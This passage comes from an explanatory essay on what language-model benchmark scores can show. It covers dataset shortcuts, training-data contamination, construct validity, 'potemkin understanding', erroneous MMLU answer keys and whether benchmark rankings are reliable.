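The same reversal had appeared on the original MNLI in the Qwen and Olmo models. Items that the simple classifier could solve from the hypothesis lost 2.0 to 7.5 fewer points than other items when the nouns were deleted, and 2.3 to 4.4 more points when only nouns and verbs remained.

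Talman and Chatzikyriakidis describe the second kind of damage as removing function words, such as "the", "of" and "not", which hold a sentence together. It also removes adjectives and adverbs, which their full results suggest matter most. On MNLI, Qwen kept 34% with only nouns and verbs but 76% with adjectives and adverbs as well, although prepositions, articles and pronouns were still missing. Their word classes count "not" and "never" as adverbs, so this fits the idea that negation is the main cue. It also fits the simpler fact that deleting "never" from a sentence changes its meaning.

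### How far the conclusion reaches

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models keep scoring well on familiar NLI tests after the items are damaged because of shortcuts in the datasets, not memory. The new items are good evidence that memory of individual items isn't the explanation, but they do not show where the models learned the cues. Contamination could itself be the source of the shortcuts, because a model trained on MNLI's several hundred thousand labelled training pairs could have learned the habits of MNLI's writers without remembering any test item.

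Cues also explain only part of the difference between MNLI and ANLI. Averaged over the eight models, R without nouns was 54% on MNLI and 25% on ANLI. On the new items it was 61% in MNLI's style and 48% without the known cues, still far above the 25% on ANLI. ANLI's premises are longer, and its writers kept only items that had fooled a model. Either difference could make removing nouns more damaging. The new cue-free hypotheses were longer as well, and most items had a single annotator.

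The hosted models' results on the original MNLI are also unexplained. When the nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items solvable from the hypothesis than on the others, the opposite of what the cue explanation predicts, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. All three behaved as predicted on the new items, so they can evidently use the cues, but nobody outside the companies knows what they have memorised from MNLI.

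NLI also differs from reading comprehension, and its items are short. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran one experiment closer to a reading test, using 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies passages as evidence. They damaged only the passages. With no passage, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well their scores separated "yes" questions from "no" questions. On MNLI without the premise, the same models kept 26–51%. A simple classifier detected no usable cue in the questions, and there was no sign that the models had memorised them. The models most likely relied on biology learned in training, just as a current model may already have learned the content of the Wikipedia articles behind SQuAD.

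### Copies that a word search misses

Searching for exact runs of words cannot find a reworded test item. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded copies in part of Olmo 3's training data. They retrieved the texts closest in meaning to each test item, then had a language model judge whether solving one would be enough to solve the other. Every item in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, had at least one such copy. The best standard filter they tried caught 6.5% of the copies they had found.

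They then trained models on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a test with questions about short stories such as murder mysteries. Olmo 3's accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both the half it had trained on and the other half. In a more realistic experiment, where copies made up 5% of the training examples, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than they did after training on clean data. Part of Olmo's gap arose because training on clean data lowered its score. They estimated the amount of copying from MBPP, because the search had found no copies of MuSR. Even so, a model can improve on questions it has never seen by practising on others from the same test.

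Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found much less of this. They trained some models from scratch on ordinary web text, and others on the same text with test items inserted at random, between 1 and 256 times each. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and a set of factual questions. But accuracy on items they had left out hardly changed, and a model trained on reworded MMLU questions could not answer the originals. The results probably differ because Spiesberger and colleagues concentrated their items in a short final stage of training and added worked solutions, while Wei and colleagues scattered theirs through a huge amount of other text. When Wei and colleagues inserted items only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them.

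Leaked test items can also raise scores on reading tests. The developers' report *Olmo 3* (2025) compares two versions of a late training stage, one with benchmark text left in and one with it filtered out. Filtering substantially lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP. However, the filter also removed legitimate training questions, more than 60,000 of them for DROP, so the leaked answers may not account for the whole decline. The entire test set of GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic problems, had leaked, yet the model scored higher when it was filtered out. The report attributes this to the leaked text having a different format from the test.

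### Old exams against new ones

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can compare its scores on old and new items. In a clear example, *CoEval* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 200 public science questions until it scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%.

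Real cases are less clear, because old and new items may differ in difficulty. In *LiveK12Bench*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five models on Chinese high-school papers in mathematics and science. All five scored higher on papers from around June 2025 than on papers from March 2026, by 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 7.0 for a small Qwen model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to contamination. But GPT-5 also scored 4.7 points higher on the 2025 papers, and it is unlikely to have seen either set, since OpenAI gives September 2024 as the end of its training knowledge. The 2025 papers were probably easier. The smallest model also had the largest gap, which is odd if contamination is the cause, since Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise test items from fewer copies.

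*mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025), a study of the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology, has a similar weakness. GPT-5 scored 83.9% on the 2019 to 2025 exam papers combined and 79.5% on the 2025 paper alone. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also dropped by four or five points. The 2025 paper has 190 questions, so the sampling error for one model is about six points, and a slightly harder exam that year would also lower all three models' scores.

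Comparing items within one test avoids differences between years, but the items may still differ in difficulty. In their audit, Balepur and colleagues searched the web for each item. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU items found online and 75% on the rest. On ARC, the averages were 90% and 87%. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, however, the models did slightly worse on the items found online. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that about 24% of MMLU questions occur word for word in the training data of Olmo 2, and that Olmo 2 does better on those. Models trained on other data also do better on them, which is another reason for caution about the MMLU gap. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 10.9 points higher on these questions in science and 14.2 points higher in the humanities. Either the same questions leaked into the other models' training data too, or the questions that people copy around the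 web are easier.

Two other studies found no loss on new material. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that models did about as well on the 2025 exams as on those from 2020 to 2024. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did no worse on items based on sources from after their training ended. This is weak evidence about the newest models, since GPT-5.4 had only three such items.

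## What a benchmark score can show about understanding

A model that does as well on new exam papers as on old ones has probably not memorised the answers. Whether it understands the subject is a further question. Suppose a model gets 95% on a reading test and someone concludes that it understands what it reads. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The scoring is accurate.
2. The model found its answers by reading, not in some other way.
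3. It would do about as well on other questions that require reading.
4. A system that can answer such questions understands what it reads.

| Premise | What breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate scoring | A wrong answer key or a clumsy grader | On MMLU-Pro, a model loses a point for "does not change" because the key says "zero" |
| Answers found by reading | A cue in the item, or a memorised answer | A system returns the date that stands next to "St. Kazimierz Church" |
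| Similar results elsewhere | Questions on which the cue is missing or misleading | BiDAF switches to "Jeff Dean" when an added sentence names him |
| Answering amounts to understanding | Questions that cover too little of the ability | Every answer is a phrase in a single sentence |

A system that uses a shortcut can do equally well on new questions if they contain the same cues, as the Wikipedia questions that Miller and colleagues collected probably did. Conversely, a system that understands encyclopedia articles may do worse on Reddit posts because of their slang.

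### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They use the term "construct" for something that nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that date from the 1950s. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree more with one another than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If three mathematics tests agree with one another no more than with a test of French, they are probably not measuring mathematical ability.

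Shortcuts can fool the first check. Two reading tests written by crowdworkers under similar instructions may agree closely because word matching works on both.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark designers deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by topic with a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

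| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Took at least some items because they were readily available | 39.3% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate, because two experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They also describe only what the papers report, so they don't show whether the tests are valid. A test can contain an unnoticed artefact even when its paper includes a long argument that it measures reading.

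Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability they want to test, measure nothing else, choose representative items, disclose the weaknesses of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. One of their examples of an unrepresentative test is AIME, a mathematics competition that pupils take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is a poor guide to how a model handles large numbers.

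They also apply the list to GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but are less sure that the score measures logical reasoning. GSM8K's creators wrote that the problems also require reading comprehension.

Designers who follow the list could still miss the shortcuts in SQuAD or SNLI. The list does not explicitly include a partial-input test, and its error analysis covers the questions that models get wrong, whereas a shortcut mostly produces right answers. Weissenborn and colleagues learned how well their rule explained FastQA by checking 50 correct answers.

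### Defining comprehension first

Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, argue that a reading test cannot be valid until its designers have worked out what reading comprehension is. They take their account from the psychology of reading, where an influential model distinguishes three levels:

- **Surface structure:** the words and grammar of each sentence.
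- **Textbase:** the statements the text makes and the links between neighbouring ones, such as who "she" refers to.
- **Situation model:** a coherent picture of what is going on, organised by time, place, cause, intention and the things involved.

On this view, comprehending a text means building the situation model that best explains it, given what the reader already knows. In one example, a princess climbs out of a high tower while her mother is asleep, wanders off and reaches a forest. The question "Who climbed out of the castle?" requires only the surface structure. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" requires the textbase, because the reader has to connect "she" with the princess and the climb with an escape. A third question asks what would happen if the mother were not asleep. The princess would soon be caught, but that answer isn't in the passage, so the reader needs a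 situation model to imagine a different course of events.

Percy Liang had questions of the third kind in mind when he said in 2018 that school reading exercises were harder than SQuAD. Sugawara and colleagues think most datasets hardly test this level.

Designers can use a definition to decide which questions to write, but a system may still answer them in an unintended way. Sugawara and colleagues point out that a reader could answer the second question just by looking for a place. Similarly, on the third question, which is multiple-choice, a model that has read thousands of fairy tales might choose "the princess would be caught soon" without reading the passage. Sugawara and colleagues therefore also ask for shortcut-proof questions and for tasks that require the system to explain its answer. Explanations are a weak safeguard with language models, whose written reasoning may not describe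 how they reached an answer.

### Finite tests and general claims

Sugawara and colleagues quote a 2013 definition under which a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer any question about it that most native speakers could answer. No test can include every such question. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that benchmarks therefore can't support claims about general abilities such as "language understanding". Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

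"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" compares benchmarks that are said to measure general ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. It argues that each benchmark, like the museum, is a specific, finite collection that someone assembled in a particular setting. The paper does not object to using benchmarks for narrower purposes.

The main difficulty is drawing a fair sample of questions, not the finite size of the test. Ten thousand questions are enough to estimate how a system would do on a million more of the same kind, just as a poll of a thousand voters can describe a country. But pollsters know which population they are sampling, and nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language. Raji and colleagues' argument is therefore strong against claims about understanding in general, but weak against narrower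 claims such as "this system can answer factual questions about Wikipedia paragraphs".

School exams, like benchmarks, have a limited number of questions, yet few people doubt that a pupil who does well on a chemistry exam knows some chemistry. Critics of benchmarks need to explain why a good score is weaker evidence of knowledge for a model than for a pupil.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand in other ways, they may pass tests designed for people without understanding the concept.

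They state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct one. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of texts for which:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who gets every item in *S* right must have the correct interpretation. This holds only for interpretations in *F*ₕ, so a model whose interpretation lies outside that set can get all of *S* right and still be wrong on other items. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

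To test whether models can use the concepts they can define, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to classify examples, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme where one was needed, and then correctly classified the words as not rhyming.

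Two other tests needed no human graders. In the first, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. In the second, a model that had correctly answered an MMLU question wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded deliberately wrong answers, so that it could not do well by approving everything.

Some of the published rates are twice the actual share of errors, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that 1 means no better than guessing. The table gives both figures.

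| Test | Published rate | Actual share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognising its own examples | 0.22 | about 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | about 31% |

The study's main weakness is that it reports no human scores on these tasks. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition does not prove that a person understands a concept either. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a keystone set may need more than a definition. In a further analysis, they also required correct answers to some classification questions, and found that this only modestly improved models' performance on ten more questions. This makes it less likely that the result came from using the definition alone as the keystone, but it does not show how people would perform.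 They give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, but these are weaker evidence than measured human scores.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. For the psychological biases, the examples to classify were 40 responses from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists, hired online, judged which biases each response showed.

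Mancoridis and colleagues call the 0.62 a lower bound because their method misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own bad answer. That is true only if every inconsistency comes from misunderstanding the concept. In their example, Claude knew that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then described two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly called them third cousins, and later rejected that answer. The rejection could be a slip in counting generations, which a person might also make.

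The argument about human misunderstandings does not depend on these numbers. It supports Davis's objection that exams leave out what "any fool knows", and adds a reason why the omission matters more for a model than for a person. But the experiment shows only that some models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed to apply definitions they could state. It does not show that they failed in ways no person would.

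### When people use cues too

Pupils who do not know an answer may also use cues, such as choosing the longest option or the only one that fits the grammar of the question. Educators have rules for writing options partly for this reason. If nobody discards a pupil's exam result because of a few lucky guesses, it may seem unfair to discard a model's score.

This is a good defence of the claim that the model would get a certain mark on the exam, but a poor defence of the claim that it knows as much as a pupil with the same mark, unless cues helped both equally. A pupil who knows 70% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random has an expected mark of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.25, or 77.5%. A model that knows only 50%, but answers the rest using a cue that is right 55% of the time, has an expected mark of 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.55, which is also 77.5%. A pupil has usually seen a few past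 papers, whereas the systems in many of the earlier experiments had trained on thousands of questions by the same writers.

Using a cue can sometimes be evidence of the ability a benchmark is meant to test, as when a model guesses a hidden question about renewable resources from the answer options. But choosing an option because it lacks a unit is not evidence that the model understands physics.

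The most direct way to settle such a dispute is to change the cue and test people as well as systems. Adding one sentence to a SQuAD paragraph lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the scores of 2017 systems by about 29, so the fact that people are also distracted doesn't excuse those systems. On HotpotQA, by contrast, graduate students did almost as well without the linking paragraph. A system that manages without it is therefore doing something people do too, and the fault lies mainly with the questions.

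### Benchmarks as rankings

A benchmark score may be useful even if it shows little about understanding. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts much of the case against benchmarks, including that researchers may build models that exploit artefacts. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase repeated in the introduction to a Quanta Magazine interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He thinks benchmarks worked because they ranked systems correctly, even when the scores themselves meant little.

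His best evidence comes from image recognition and appears in an essay about the book, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order, although accuracy generally differs between datasets.

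Reading tests of the same period fit this pattern fairly well. SQuAD scores accounted for 89% of the variation in systems' scores on Amazon reviews, even though the average F1 there was 17 points lower. Using benchmarks to rank systems is also close to what the word first meant in computing. Raji and colleagues trace it to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same programs on several computers to decide which to buy.

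Hardt gives two reasons why rankings are less reliable for language models. First, models are trained on different data, so a worse model may rank higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. Second, many benchmarks now combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, which creates paradoxes similar to those that arise when combining votes. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the best ones.

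He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before the test to correct for unequal preparation. This would make the comparison fairer, but it could also teach every model the dataset's artefacts, as happened when Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on MMLU-Pro's answer options alone.

On recent multiple-choice tests, the rankings of systems held up on Balepur and Rudinger's paired questions but changed when the options were removed. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the systems understand the questions, because a test can correctly identify the best of ten systems that all rely mainly on word matching.

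### Wrong answer keys

The first premise, that scoring is accurate, does not always hold. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes MMLU-Redux, for which experts rechecked 5,700 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, and estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Of the virology questions checked, 57% had an error. The errors include unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys.

On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a preprint that used models to find incorrect answer keys in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option and the answer key listed a different one.

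MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found another 29 wrong keys and could not settle the last six, so the key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and GDP. In the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because GDP counts only what a country produces.

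Unanimous disagreement is a reliable sign of a wrong key, but it misses many. The questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and all twelve models disagreed with only 34 of those, or 40%. If the method finds the same share of all wrong keys, and it found 63, the total would be about 158, or 3% of the questions. This estimate is rough because some errors are easier to spot than others.

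Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are close to 100%. If 3% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and a model that scores 98% must have given some wrong answers that match the key. It may have guessed them, made the same mistakes as the examiner, or memorised the key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that bad questions or labels caused most of the apparent errors on most of the nearly solved benchmarks it examined. Almost every model still made some real mistakes on the corrected versions.

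Grading software can also be at fault. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives the example of a program that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00".

Removing questions with faulty answer keys can have little effect on how models rank. In *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the keys, upheld 125 of its 136 objections. Removing those 125 questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points but changed their order only by separating two that had been tied. The rise was partly due to how the questions were selected, since 552 of those audited were ones that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve had missed. The auditor was also a language model and may share some of the tested models' mistakes.

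### One score, several abilities

A score can have a correct key and still be hard to interpret because the questions require more than one ability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute published in September 2026, looks for such mixtures. It builds on item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers. With two abilities, the usual formula is:

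P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's levels of the two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the question depends on each, and b reflects its difficulty. For a question with a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = 0.5 and b = 0, a model with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0 has an 82% chance of answering correctly, and so does a model with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 3. The two models would score the same on such questions, although their abilities are different.

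Ai2 fitted a model of this kind to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six about reasoning and ten about safety. The fitted model had no labels for these two groups, but its two main dimensions matched them. Most benchmarks measured what their names suggest, but some did not. Scores on BBQ, which is meant to test whether a language model relies on social stereotypes, depended much more on general reasoning than on safety. In one question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, for example, a language model has to keep track of who did what before stereotypes become relevant. A language model can therefore do badly on BBQ because it is confused rather than prejudiced.

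HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. It combines requests for phishing emails, which are closely related to safety, with requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which are much less so.

BenchMIRT can show that a score reflects a mixture of abilities, but not that the measure of each ability is free of shortcuts. It infers abilities from which models get which questions right, so if stronger models were also better at spotting cues in the answer options, questions with cues would look like good tests of reasoning. It can also separate only the abilities that the chosen benchmarks distinguish. With six reasoning tests and ten safety tests, it grouped knowledge, reading and mathematics together as "general reasoning", and separating them would require a different selection of benchmarks.

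### What work outside the tests settles

Language models now do demanding work that has no answer key. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and the mathematician Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A proof checker examines each step, so an argument that merely resembles a proof fails. Results like these show that the best models can do more than exploit cues in test questions.

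A model's ability to help prove a theorem does not make these tests valid. The same model may still choose the right option on MMLU-Pro because it is the only one without a unit, and a much weaker model may get the point using the same cue. The proof is also not evidence about other models with similar scores, or about the reading systems of 2017. Mathematical ability makes it harder to attribute a model's good answers to word matching alone, but it is not direct evidence that the model can understand why a character in a story did something.

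Published failures are also a poor guide to current models. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argued that altered test items and studies of models' internal workings gave strong evidence against robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of the findings that disappeared were failures such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long text. The error rates for potemkin understanding may have fallen too. But developers can train models on published failures, so a fix can be narrow.

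Models still fail some simple questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 easy questions, some with pictures, in groups of four similar ones. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly at the first attempt, but on average they succeeded consistently across a whole group only 85.8% of the time.

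The lower figure may not reflect a deeper problem. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are unrelated, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also chose questions partly because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising, so the set is not a representative sample of easy tasks. And 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing something in a picture, which a reading test does not measure.
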